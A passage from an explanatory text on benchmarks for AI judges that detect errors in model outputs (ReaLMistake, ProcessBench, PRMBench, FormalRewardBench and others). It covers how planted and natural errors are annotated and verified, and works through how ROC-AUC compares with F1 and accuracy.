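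A majority vote can make low recall worse. If each of five runs has an independent 30% chance of flagging a mistake, the chance that at least three flag it is only 16%. The researchers saw a similar drop when they pooled 12 verdicts, from three open models with four prompts each. On GPT-4's fact verifications, the three models' average recall was 48%, but the vote's recall was 28.4%.

Summing the flags, as DeepSeek-GRM sums its scores, would preserve more information than taking a majority vote, but it cannot recover an error that the judge never flags. When Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on the same items, it flagged only 42% of the omissions at least once.

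### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A judge can flag a faulty response without finding the actual error. In one response, for example, GPT-4 wrongly placed the Grieg crater on Mars. GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 1.5 72B passed the response and repeated the error. Mixtral 8x7B flagged it for not mentioning the assumed date, although the prompt did not require this. Llama 2 70B flagged it partly because the question supposedly asked about a future event in the past tense. Both flags count as correct detections, although neither judge mentioned the crater's real location.

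A fact-verification item shows the same problem in stronger judges. The claim to check was that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The supplied passages mentioned Adams's career at Widnes but not his birthplace. GPT-4 wrote that the passages confirmed the birthplace, failed to check the age and called the case unclear, when the right conclusion was "not supported". Four of the five judges, including GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus, flagged this response, but all four accepted its false claim about the birthplace.

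Kamoi and colleagues read these five judges' explanations for 20 GPT-4 responses per task. GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations but still made mistakes, especially on the math problems. The three open models more often gave wrong reasoning even when their verdict was correct. Precision and recall on ReaLMistake therefore overstate how often a judge finds the actual error. This matters more if someone uses the explanations to correct flagged responses than if an operator only discards them.

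More recent judges have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 on solutions whose errors experts had identified. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but worse at naming the flaw. The best model on those questions identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. Another language model graded whether each description of the error matched the expert's, so the figure also depends on that model's grading.

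The problem also occurs when judges compare two responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports how often judges chose the response that people preferred but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Training can reduce the problem by rewarding the explanation as well as the choice. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a judge received a reward only when both were correct, and agreement between its reasons and the reference reasons rose from 25% to 37%.

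### What the design leaves out

The requirement that annotators agree excludes many everyday uses of chatbots, including summaries, advice and creative writing, so a judge could do well on ReaLMistake and still be poor at recognising a misleading summary. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that a benchmark for ambiguous errors could average several annotators' labels for each response, but this would cost more and would require annotators who represent the wider public.

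The items had to be checkable, which also kept them short and fairly elementary. The prompts average between about 120 and 520 tokens, and checking a response takes high-school mathematics, Wikipedia or the supplied text. ReaLMistake therefore provides little evidence about errors in long documents or in work that only a specialist can assess. Its labels also do not distinguish serious errors from small ones, so a math problem that omits a required type of number gets the same label as one with a wrong answer.

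The mistakes come from two models released in 2023. Newer models probably make fewer of the same mistakes and more that are harder to notice, so a judge's recall on ReaLMistake may not predict how many errors it would catch in their responses. The original study tested judges from 2023 and early 2024. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues added ROC-AUC results for their own reward models and for several general models from 2024. There appear to be no published ReaLMistake results for models released in 2026, so the low recall of GPT-4 and Claude 3 in 2024 is not a reliable measure of current judges.

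## Planted errors, located errors and other ways to annotate mistakes

Collecting ReaLMistake's natural errors took a lot of work because experts had to read every response. Planting errors in good responses takes less work because whoever inserts an error already knows where it is. Dataset builders also have to choose between labeling a whole response and marking where it goes wrong, and they need a way to verify that supposedly error-free responses contain no errors.

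### Five ways to spoil a proof

Formal mathematics is a convenient place to plant errors because software can confirm that each one breaks the proof. In the language Lean, a type checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct Lean proofs of olympiad-level problems with incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the incorrect proofs using five strategies, each of which produced 50 of the 250 pairs.

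The table gives results for four judges, two general-purpose models and two (Selene and CompassJudger) trained for judging. Each judge saw each pair of proofs in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the valid proof both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first proof shown would score zero.

| Strategy | The incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
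|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | A correct proof with one point altered, such as a swap of two similar assumptions | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | A theorem-proving model's failed attempt, plus comments defending the mistake | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% |
| Python code | A Python program in place of a formal proof | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% |
| Forced mistake | A proof with an error that such models often make, such as misapplying a lemma | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% |
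| Verbose proof | A long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% |

The strategies' order of difficulty varied by judge. The two specialised judges almost always rejected the Python programs, which only requires recognising the wrong language, but did worse than chance on forced mistakes and verbose proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most trouble with minimal changes, and GPT-5.2 did best on forced mistakes.

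The mix of strategies can therefore change which judge scores higher. Averaged over all five strategies, Selene-1-70B scored 44.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 37.2%. Without the Python pairs, GPT-5.2 led by 37.0% to 31.5%. It is debatable whether those pairs belong in a test of error detection, since the program may compute the right answer and fail only because the task called for a formal proof.

### Natural errors are harder for reward models

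RewardBench 2 has the most direct comparison of natural and induced errors. For its factuality questions, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from nine models, as well as answers from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Each test item needed three inaccurate answers, and the researchers tried drawing these only from the ordinary answers, only from the instructed ones, and from both. Reward models scored lowest when all the errors were natural.

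Malik and colleagues did not publish the size of the gap, and the reward models had to pick the best of four answers rather than judge one alone. The result is still a warning for error detection, because the same difference probably affects both tasks. A model asked to make a mistake usually alters a fact it can state correctly, so a judge that has the same knowledge can detect the change. A natural mistake often comes from missing knowledge, which the judge may also lack.

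In an item about cricket from the finished benchmark, the errors differ in how much a judge must know to catch them. One inaccurate answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which a judge could reject because the phrase is so odd. Another says each team gets at least four innings in a Test match, and a judge has to know that a team bats at most twice to catch that error. Malik and colleagues did not state whether either error was induced.

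A judge's recall on planted errors is therefore likely to overstate its recall on the mistakes models make on their own. The size of the gap depends on how the errors are planted, and the minimal changes in FormalRewardBench show that planted errors can be hard even for strong judges to detect. A high score on planted errors is weaker evidence that a judge will do well in use than a low score is that it will do badly.

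There may not be enough natural errors to use on their own. Malik and colleagues combined 213 natural completions with 269 induced ones because the natural ones alone would have been too few. Planting errors also lets a builder cover rare types of error and compare them under similar conditions.

In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used both planted and natural errors to train a reward model that looks for differences between an image, such as a chart, and a copy that another model made by writing code. They had strong models insert errors from a fixed list of types to get systematic coverage. They also collected copies from weaker models that hadn't been told to make errors, because the mistakes in these resemble those the reward model has to detect in use.

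Published corrections are another source of natural errors. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a similar collection of mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. These errors were subtle enough for the authors to miss at first. But a correction covers only the errors someone noticed, so the paper may contain others.

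### Finding the earliest wrong step

Several judges flagged the faulty answers about the Grieg crater for irrelevant reasons and still got credit. A test can prevent this by requiring the judge to locate the error.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the errors are natural. For each solution, the judge must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct.

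In one problem, the solver must find an integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The steps of one model's solution, numbered from 0 as in the benchmark, are:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: Subtracting 360° from 568° gives cos 208°.
- Step 2: Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), this equals cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Since cos(−θ) = cos θ, this equals cos 28°.

The earliest error is in step 2, because cos(180° − θ) is actually −cos θ. Step 3 applies a true rule to a wrong value, so two careful annotators could disagree about whether it is an error. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error to avoid such disputes.

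Locating the first wrong step is a stricter test than flagging a faulty response. Suppose a judge flags 90 out of 100 faulty solutions but identifies the first wrong step in only 60. Its recall is 90% if any flag counts, but its accuracy on those 100 solutions is only 60% under ProcessBench's scoring. Guessing is also less likely to succeed. A coin toss gives the right verdict on half of all responses, but a judge that knows a nine-step solution contains an error has only an 11% chance of guessing the first wrong step.

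ProcessBench combines the accuracy on faulty solutions, a_f, with the accuracy on clean ones, a_c:

F1 = 2 × a_f × a_c / (a_f + a_c)

The judge in the example scores 69%, but would score 85% if any flag on a faulty solution counted. A judge that passes every solution scores 0, as does one that flags every solution. This F1 combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on clean ones, rather than precision with recall, so changing the ratio of faulty to clean solutions doesn't directly affect the score.

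Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they need a rule for locating an error from those scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step whose estimated probability of being valid falls below 0.5 as the predicted error, and passes the solution if there is no such step. This rule flags a solution exactly when its lowest step score is below 0.5, so that lowest score can serve as a pointwise score for the whole response.

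Such a model has more chances to raise a false alarm on a long solution. If it wrongly flags each correct step with an independent probability of 5%, it will flag about 40% of error-free ten-step solutions. A threshold that works for short solutions may therefore be too strict for long ones. Zheng and colleagues chose the thresholds for two of their process reward models on the grade-school problems, where solutions average about five steps, and applied them to olympiad problems, where solutions average seven to nine.

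In the original 2024 tests, the reasoning model o1-mini had an average F1 of 87.9%, GPT-4o 61.9% and the best process reward model 56.5%. That reward model was trained on human labels for individual steps. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on estimates of how often each step led to a correct final answer, reached 31.5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such estimates are weak because they depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions and because a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty steps.

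### Types of error and expert descriptions

An overall score for locating errors doesn't show which types of error a judge misses. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts 6,216 items into nine categories. For eight of them, GPT-4o rewrote correct mathematics solutions to contain a particular fault. The benchmark labels every step, giving 83,456 labels in total. The items average 13 steps, of which about two are faulty.

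The table gives scores out of 100 for human testers and the average for 14 open process reward models.

| What the solution contains | Humans | Process reward models |
|---|---|---|
| A redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 |
| A false statement | 84.8 | 61.5 |
| A contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 |
| A rule that does not apply in this setting | 81.3 | 56.3 |
| A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 |
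| A missing condition or assumption | 81.6 | 54.4 |
| A subtly altered statement that looks true | 82.1 | 59.5 |
| No error, but an alternative correct method | 96.2 | 95.3 |

A redundant step counts as an error here even though the solution remains correct. A judge looking for mistakes would be right to accept the solution, so the low average for redundancy may partly reflect a different definition of error.

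The last row shows why clean items are uninformative by themselves. A model that accepts nearly every step will score well on solutions without errors. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 99.8 on the alternative methods but only 54.2 overall.

Step labels work best for solutions that divide neatly into steps. FindTheFlaws (Recchia et al.) instead collects expert descriptions of errors in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Models made the errors in the medical answers without being asked to, on questions selected to trip them up, while experts wrote the flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. Some of the other datasets have labels for each sentence.

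A description of an error can show whether a judge understood the problem, but it is harder to score than a step number. To measure this difficulty, Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and had it describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's in only 78.5% of cases. Some mismatches must be o3's own mistakes, but the researchers also saw them as a sign that an error's location can be ambiguous even when the correct answer is known.

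The hardest items in FindTheFlaws were arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, the conclusion that a program is faulty might be correct, but the line cited as the cause works. The best model identified the flaw in the argument in 40% of cases, compared with 26% for the human expert baseline. Errors are evidently easier to find when they lead to a wrong conclusion, so a test made only of arguments with wrong conclusions won't show how often a model misses errors behind correct ones.

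### Matching a list of errors to the annotations

Long responses can contain several errors, so some benchmarks let the judge return a list. The scorer then decides which predicted errors correspond to annotated ones and computes:

precision = matched predictions / all predictions

recall = matched annotations / all annotations

Suppose annotators found three errors in a report, and a judge lists five, two of which match. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 50%. These scores count individual errors. If the annotators had only labeled the whole report as flawed, the judge would be counted as correct for flagging it.

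Matching is easy when both lists contain step numbers and harder when they contain descriptions. "The total ignores the discount" and "the final price is too high" might refer to the same mistake or to two different ones. Visual-ERM's benchmark of 1,335 image pairs uses a language model to match the descriptions. It also compares the total severity the judge assigned with the total from the annotations, since a judge could find every small flaw but miss a serious one.

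Any prediction without a match counts against precision, even if it is a real error that the annotators missed. OpenAI notes this limit in its evaluation of an automated code reviewer. The test set includes only problems that people had already found, so more human checking is the only way to tell whether a new problem reported by the reviewer is real.

The collection of corrected mathematics papers has the same limit. In tests from May 2026, two verification methods missed roughly 40% of the annotated errors even when run eight times per paper, and they predicted several errors per paper that matched no annotation. The missed errors are clear failures, but the unmatched predictions are probably a mixture of false alarms and real errors that nobody had reported, and precision alone cannot separate them.

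### How well judges now find errors in research papers

A benchmark of policy research suggests that recall has improved very quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) developed CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) to check economics papers that AI systems write from start to finish. The papers estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, and CRED defines the kinds of error a judge should find in them.

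On papers with a single error, the first reasoning models had a recall of around 30% about 18 months before the study. By February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest price of reaching 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure covers only recall, which a judge could raise to 100% by reporting every possible error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately by having an expert decide whether the reported errors were real. They used Codex 5.5 high because it had the highest recall when they chose a model. The 99% recall comes from a different model, so the two figures don't give an operating point for either one.

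Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. The researchers tested this with 18 combinations of model and settings, compared with 80 for the single-error papers, and had not yet included all the newest models. Real drafts can easily have several errors, so the single-error result probably overstates recall in ordinary use. The judges' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use for choosing which papers could skip human review.

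Recall differs widely between CRED and the mathematics collection, with nearly perfect recall on one and about 60% on the other. The tests differ in subject, models used and definition of an error, so the gap has no single explanation. CRED's results apply to the types of error in its classification, and the current version is not expected to cover every possible defect.

### How builders certify clean responses

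A false-alarm rate is only as reliable as the evidence that the responses labeled clean contain no errors. Showing that a response has no errors is harder than showing that it has one, because an annotator can label a response faulty after finding a single mistake but must check all of it before labeling it clean.

FormalRewardBench has unusually strong evidence for its labels because Lean verified every correct proof and confirmed that the incorrect ones failed, except for the Python programs, which Lean cannot check. Ulusan and colleagues inspected only 50 of the 250 pairs, mainly to check that the errors were plausible and not trivial. Few other fields have such a checker. Lean can also confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement correctly expresses the original problem.

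In ordinary mathematics, a solution can reach the correct final answer despite a faulty step. The table gives the share of ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers in which annotators found such a step.

| Source of the problems | Correct answer but a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

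If a dataset builder had labeled all 500 Omni-MATH solutions that reached the correct answer as error-free, 259 of the labels would have been wrong. A perfect judge would flag those 259 solutions and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 51.8%, while a judge that checked only final answers would appear to have a rate of zero.

Zheng and colleagues therefore had people with doctoral-level mathematical training check every step, using a reference solution. Three experts checked each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth could be added until three gave the same result. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that remained in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in 47.8% of the faulty solutions and agreed that there was no error in 80.1% of the correct ones.

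The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed on them. Discarding doubtful cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the hardest problems. A judge may therefore score higher on the rest than it would on all the solutions the models wrote.

Malik and colleagues used models instead of experts for their factuality questions. GPT-4o labeled the answers, then Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate answer in each group of four. The researchers dropped the groups on which the two models disagreed, again about 30%, and spot-checked the rest. This is much cheaper than expert annotation, but an answer labeled accurate can contain an error that both models overlooked, and judges are also most likely to miss such errors.

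PRMBench started from solutions in which human annotators had already labeled every step correct. This saves work, but each planted change still needs checking, because a rewrite can fail to introduce an error or introduce one other than the intended error. Volunteers checked 10% of the items and accepted over 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. If the sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 items could have a defective change.

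When a response labelled clean contains an error, a judge that correctly flags it is counted as raising a false alarm, which makes good judges look worse. Suppose 40 of 800 responses labelled clean are actually faulty, and a judge has a true recall of 75% and a true false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 30 of the 40 faulty responses and 76 of the 760 clean ones, so its measured false-alarm rate is 106 out of 800, or about 13%. A perfect judge would have a measured rate of 5%. On the 40 mislabelled responses, a judge that missed every error would score better than one that found them. These labels also distort ROC-AUC.

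Hidden errors cause a further problem in benchmarks that score location. If a builder plants an error in step 6 of a solution that already had an unnoticed error in step 3, the benchmark will label step 6 as the earliest error, and a judge that correctly picks step 3 will get no credit. Builders can find some of these mistakes by having experts review the judges' flags that disagree with the labels, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did by having an expert adjudicate reported errors. Reviewing only those flags would still miss errors that neither the annotators nor the judges caught.

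## How ROC-AUC is calculated and why it is used for error detection

A judge's recall and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, combines them across all thresholds into one number.

### The curve and the area under it

Suppose a judge scores ten responses on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is better. The five faulty responses receive 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the five clean ones receive 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. An operator flags every response that scores at or below a threshold, starting with one too low to flag anything and raising it step by step.

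| Threshold | Faulty flagged | Clean flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The ROC curve plots these operating points, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, and joins them with straight lines. In this example, the curve rises along the left edge to a recall of 0.4, slopes up to a recall of 1.0 at a false-alarm rate of 0.6, and then runs flat to the top right corner.

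The area under the curve divides into five vertical strips, each 0.2 wide. The strip between false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.2 has an average height of 0.5, so its area is 0.10. The other four have areas of 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.20, and the total is 0.82.

If every faulty response scored below every clean one, some threshold would flag all the faulty responses and no clean ones, and the area would be 1. Random scores give an area of about 0.5. An area below 0.5 means the judge tends to give faulty responses higher scores than clean ones.

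### The same number from pairs of responses

The area has a second definition that doesn't involve thresholds. Take every possible pair of one clean and one faulty response, and give the judge 1 point if the clean response scores higher, half a point if the two scores are equal, and nothing if the faulty response scores higher. ROC-AUC is the average number of points per pair:

ROC-AUC = P(clean score > faulty score) + ½ × P(clean score = faulty score)

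The ten responses form 25 such pairs:

| Clean response's score | Faulty responses scoring lower | Faulty responses with the same score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 3 | 20.5 |

The result is 20.5 out of 25, or 0.82 again. The two methods agree because each strip under the curve corresponds to one clean response. When the threshold reaches the clean response that scored 7, it has already passed three of the five faulty responses, so the strip starts at a height of 0.6. A fourth faulty response also scored 7 and crosses the threshold at the same time, so the top of the strip slopes from 0.6 to 0.8. The slope adds a triangle with half the area the strip would have gained if that faulty response had scored lower, which is why a tie counts as half a point.

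Half credit for ties also makes sense because a coin toss between two responses with equal scores would pick the faulty one half the time. A judge that gives every response a 7 therefore gets an ROC-AUC of 0.5, the same as random scoring.

With so few responses, ties can noticeably change the area. If a finer scale ranked the three tied pairs correctly, the area would rise to 22/25, or 0.88, and if it ranked them all wrongly, the area would fall to 0.76.

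The pair interpretation comes from research on perception. In 1966 the psychologists David Green and John Swets showed that the area equals the chance of a correct answer when a person receives two stimuli, one containing a signal and one only noise, and must say which contains the signal. Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, connected the area to the Mann–Whitney statistic, an older statistic for testing whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another.

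Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained both results to radiologists. In their example, a reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patients | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

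Each of the 33 normal images rated 1 ranks below 48 abnormal images and ties with three. Each tie counts as half a point, so these images contribute 33 × 49.5 = 1,633.5 points. The total across all five columns is 2,642 points from 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs, an AUC of 0.893. The reader rated each image separately, just as a judge scores single responses, and in both cases the pairs are formed only to calculate the AUC.

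A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the gap to the coarse scale, which forces a reader to give the same rating to images that look somewhat different. Judges that use only a few whole-number scores probably lose some area in the same way.

Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error, which measures how much the area would vary from one sample of cases to another. For an area A measured on n_F faulty and n_C clean responses, it is approximately:

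SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_F × n_C) }

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). GPT-4's fact verifications in ReaLMistake consist of 88 faulty and 52 clean responses. A judge with an area of 0.70 on them would have a standard error of about 0.044, and a 95% interval from roughly 0.61 to 0.79. A difference of two or three points between judges on one such set is therefore weak evidence, although scoring the same responses with both judges allows a more precise comparison than the formula suggests.

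### Comparing datasets with different shares of errors

F1 can reward a judge that has no ability to find errors. If a judge flags every response, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the error prevalence p, so:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A judge that labels every response faulty has an F1 of 0.89 when 80% of responses are faulty and 0.33 when 20% are. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5 in both cases, because it gives every response the same score and ROC-AUC counts each tie between a clean and a faulty response as half.

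Error prevalence has a large effect on F1 in ReaLMistake, where between 62% and 81% of the responses in each set contain errors. Kamoi and colleagues compared their 12 judges with a baseline that flags responses at random, as often as errors occur, so its F1 equals the prevalence. Flagging every response is a harder baseline to beat, with an F1 of about 0.77 on GPT-4's responses and 0.89 on Llama 2's. It would have outscored all 12 judges on five of the six sets. On the sixth, Llama 2's math problems, only GPT-4-0125 did better, with an F1 of 0.91.

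Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, has a similar weakness. A detector that flags every response is 80% accurate when 80% of the responses are faulty, and one that flags no responses is 98% accurate when only 2% are faulty.

ROC-AUC avoids this because it is calculated from recall, which depends only on the faulty responses, and the false-alarm rate, which depends only on the clean ones. Suppose the ten-response example had four copies of each clean response, making 20 clean and five faulty. At a threshold of 5, F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, but recall would still be 0.6 and the false-alarm rate 0.2. Both rates would also stay the same at every other threshold, so the area would still be 0.82.

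This invariance applies only to the proportion of faulty to clean responses. The area under the curve will still differ between two datasets if one has subtler errors than the other.

F1 also changes with the choice of positive class. At a threshold of 8, the judge in the example has an F1 of 0.77 when "positive" means faulty. If "positive" means clean, the same verdicts give 0.57, because the judge passes only two of the five clean responses. ROC-AUC is the same under both conventions as long as the score direction is reversed along with the labels.

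### Comparing judges that have no common threshold

F1 and accuracy also require choosing a threshold. In the ten-response example, the same scores give an F1 between 0.33 and 0.77, depending on the threshold.

Judges that score on different scales cannot share a threshold. A score of 5 is middling for a judge that uses 1 to 10. It is impossible for a judge that sums eight such scores, since the lowest sum is 8, and it has no fixed meaning for a Bradley–Terry model. A researcher could choose the best threshold for each judge separately, but this requires labeled examples from outside the test set.

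ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score in the example, adding 100 to each or taking logarithms leaves all 25 comparisons unchanged, so the area stays at 0.82. The same transformation has to apply to every response, because raising only some of the scores can change their order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the scores therefore don't have to be accurate probabilities. A judge that gives every clean response 0.03 and every faulty one 0.02 has an area of 1, even though 0.03 is far too low as the probability that a clean response is correct.

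Zhang and colleagues study models that withhold answers they are likely to have got wrong, and give an example of how comparing models at different operating points can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

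### The area for a yes-or-no verdict

A judge that gives only a verdict has one operating point, with recall R and false-alarm rate F. Its ROC curve is a line from the bottom left corner to that point and another from there to the top right corner. The area under these two lines is:

ROC-AUC = (R + (1 − F)) / 2

When a judge only flags or passes each response, its ROC-AUC is the average of recall (the share of faulty responses it flags) and the share of clean responses it passes. This average is also called balanced accuracy. Counting pairs of one faulty and one clean response gives the same result. A pair counts as a win when the judge flags the faulty response and passes the clean one, and as a tie when it gives both the same verdict.

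In the tests by Kamoi and colleagues, GPT-4-0613 flagged 6.8% of the errors in GPT-4's fact verifications and raised no false alarms. Its ROC-AUC is (0.068 + 1) / 2, or 0.534. Comparing each incorrect response with each correct one gives the same result. GPT-4-0613 ranked 6.8% of these pairs correctly and tied on the other 93.2%. Ties count as half, so the total is 6.8% + 46.6%, or 53.4%.

The published precision, recall and prevalence also give approximate ROC-AUC figures for other judges on this task. The figures for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B are less exact because the published values are averages over four prompts.

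| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.6% | about 18% | 48.9% | about 0.60 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 6.8% | 0% | 12.7% | 0.534 |
| Flagging every response | 100% | 100% | 77.2% | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.2% | about 85% | 69.9% | about 0.49 |

Flagging every response and Llama 2's near-random flagging rank highest by F1 but lowest by ROC-AUC. GPT-4-0613 still has a ROC-AUC close to 0.5, even though all its flags were correct, because it left most faulty responses unflagged, like the clean ones.

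A low area also makes a judge's verdicts a poor basis for estimating how many responses are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the share of responses a judge passes is generally a biased estimate. With a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, for example, the judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. If recall and the false-alarm rate are known, a standard correction removes the bias:

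estimated share correct = (share passed + R − 1) / (R − F)

The denominator R − F equals 2 × ROC-AUC − 1, which is 0.068 for GPT-4-0613. That judge passed about 96% of the fact verifications, of which 37% were clean. The formula recovers the 37%, but dividing by 0.068 also multiplies any sampling error in the share passed by about 15. A judge with a ROC-AUC near 0.5 gives almost no usable estimate even after correction.

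### What a graded score can reveal

The area of 0.534 is based only on GPT-4-0613's written verdicts, but the model might have been able to detect more errors than it flagged. The line from its operating point to the top right corner treats all the responses it passed as equally likely to contain errors. A graded score could rank some of them as more doubtful than others.

Suppose a judge assigns each response a probability of being correct and writes "error" only if that probability is below 0.5. The numbers here are invented:

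| | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|
| Faulty responses | 0.30, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Clean responses | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 |

The written verdicts catch one of the five errors and raise no false alarms, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.60. The probabilities give 22.5/25, or 0.90. Flagging everything below 0.75 would catch four of the five errors, still with no false alarms. The judge's probabilities therefore detect errors well, but its written verdicts report too few of them.

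If the probabilities had not separated the four missed errors from the clean responses, the area would have stayed at about 0.60, and raising the threshold would have added false alarms as fast as it added correct flags.

When Xie and colleagues compared token probabilities with written verdicts, the probabilities helped their larger model considerably and their smaller one hardly at all.

The way of obtaining the score matters too. Zhang and colleagues had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer factual questions, then withheld the answers in which each model had the least confidence. They measured confidence in several ways and withheld the same number of answers each time:

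| Measure of confidence | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 59% |
| Probability of "True" when the model is asked whether its answer is true | 75% |
| Agreement in meaning among ten further answers to the same question | 85% |

These are averages over three models and three sets of questions. The answers were essentially the same in each case, so the differences come from the scoring method. The models checked their own short answers, and a judge of another model's long responses might show a different pattern. Still, ROC-AUC measures a judge together with the method that produced its scores, so a low value for one method doesn't prove that the model has no better signal.

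### How the measure reached text evaluation

Machine learning researchers adopted ROC-AUC well before language models became common. In *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Bradley (1997) recommended it over accuracy as a single measure of a classifier, partly because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common each class is.

The clearest argument for using ROC-AUC to score error detection in generated text comes from *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), which tested 12 automatic methods for checking factual consistency, meaning whether everything a text states agrees with its source. This corresponds roughly to context-faithfulness in ReaLMistake. *TRUE* combines 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and factual claims, in which every text has a yes-or-no label for consistency.

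Earlier studies had mostly measured whether a method's scores for whole systems correlated with human ratings. Such a correlation can show that a method ranks summarisation systems correctly, but not how well it detects an error in a single summary. Honovich and colleagues wanted to measure this kind of detection because developers use it to filter out bad texts. They chose ROC-AUC because it evaluates the detection of individual inconsistent texts without requiring a particular threshold, and they recommended it over correlations because it is easier to interpret and act on.

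F1 scores would have been hard to compare across their datasets because the share of inconsistent texts varies so much. It ranges from 18.4% in one set of summaries to 89.8% in another, so flagging every text as inconsistent would give an F1 of 0.31 on the first and 0.95 on the second.

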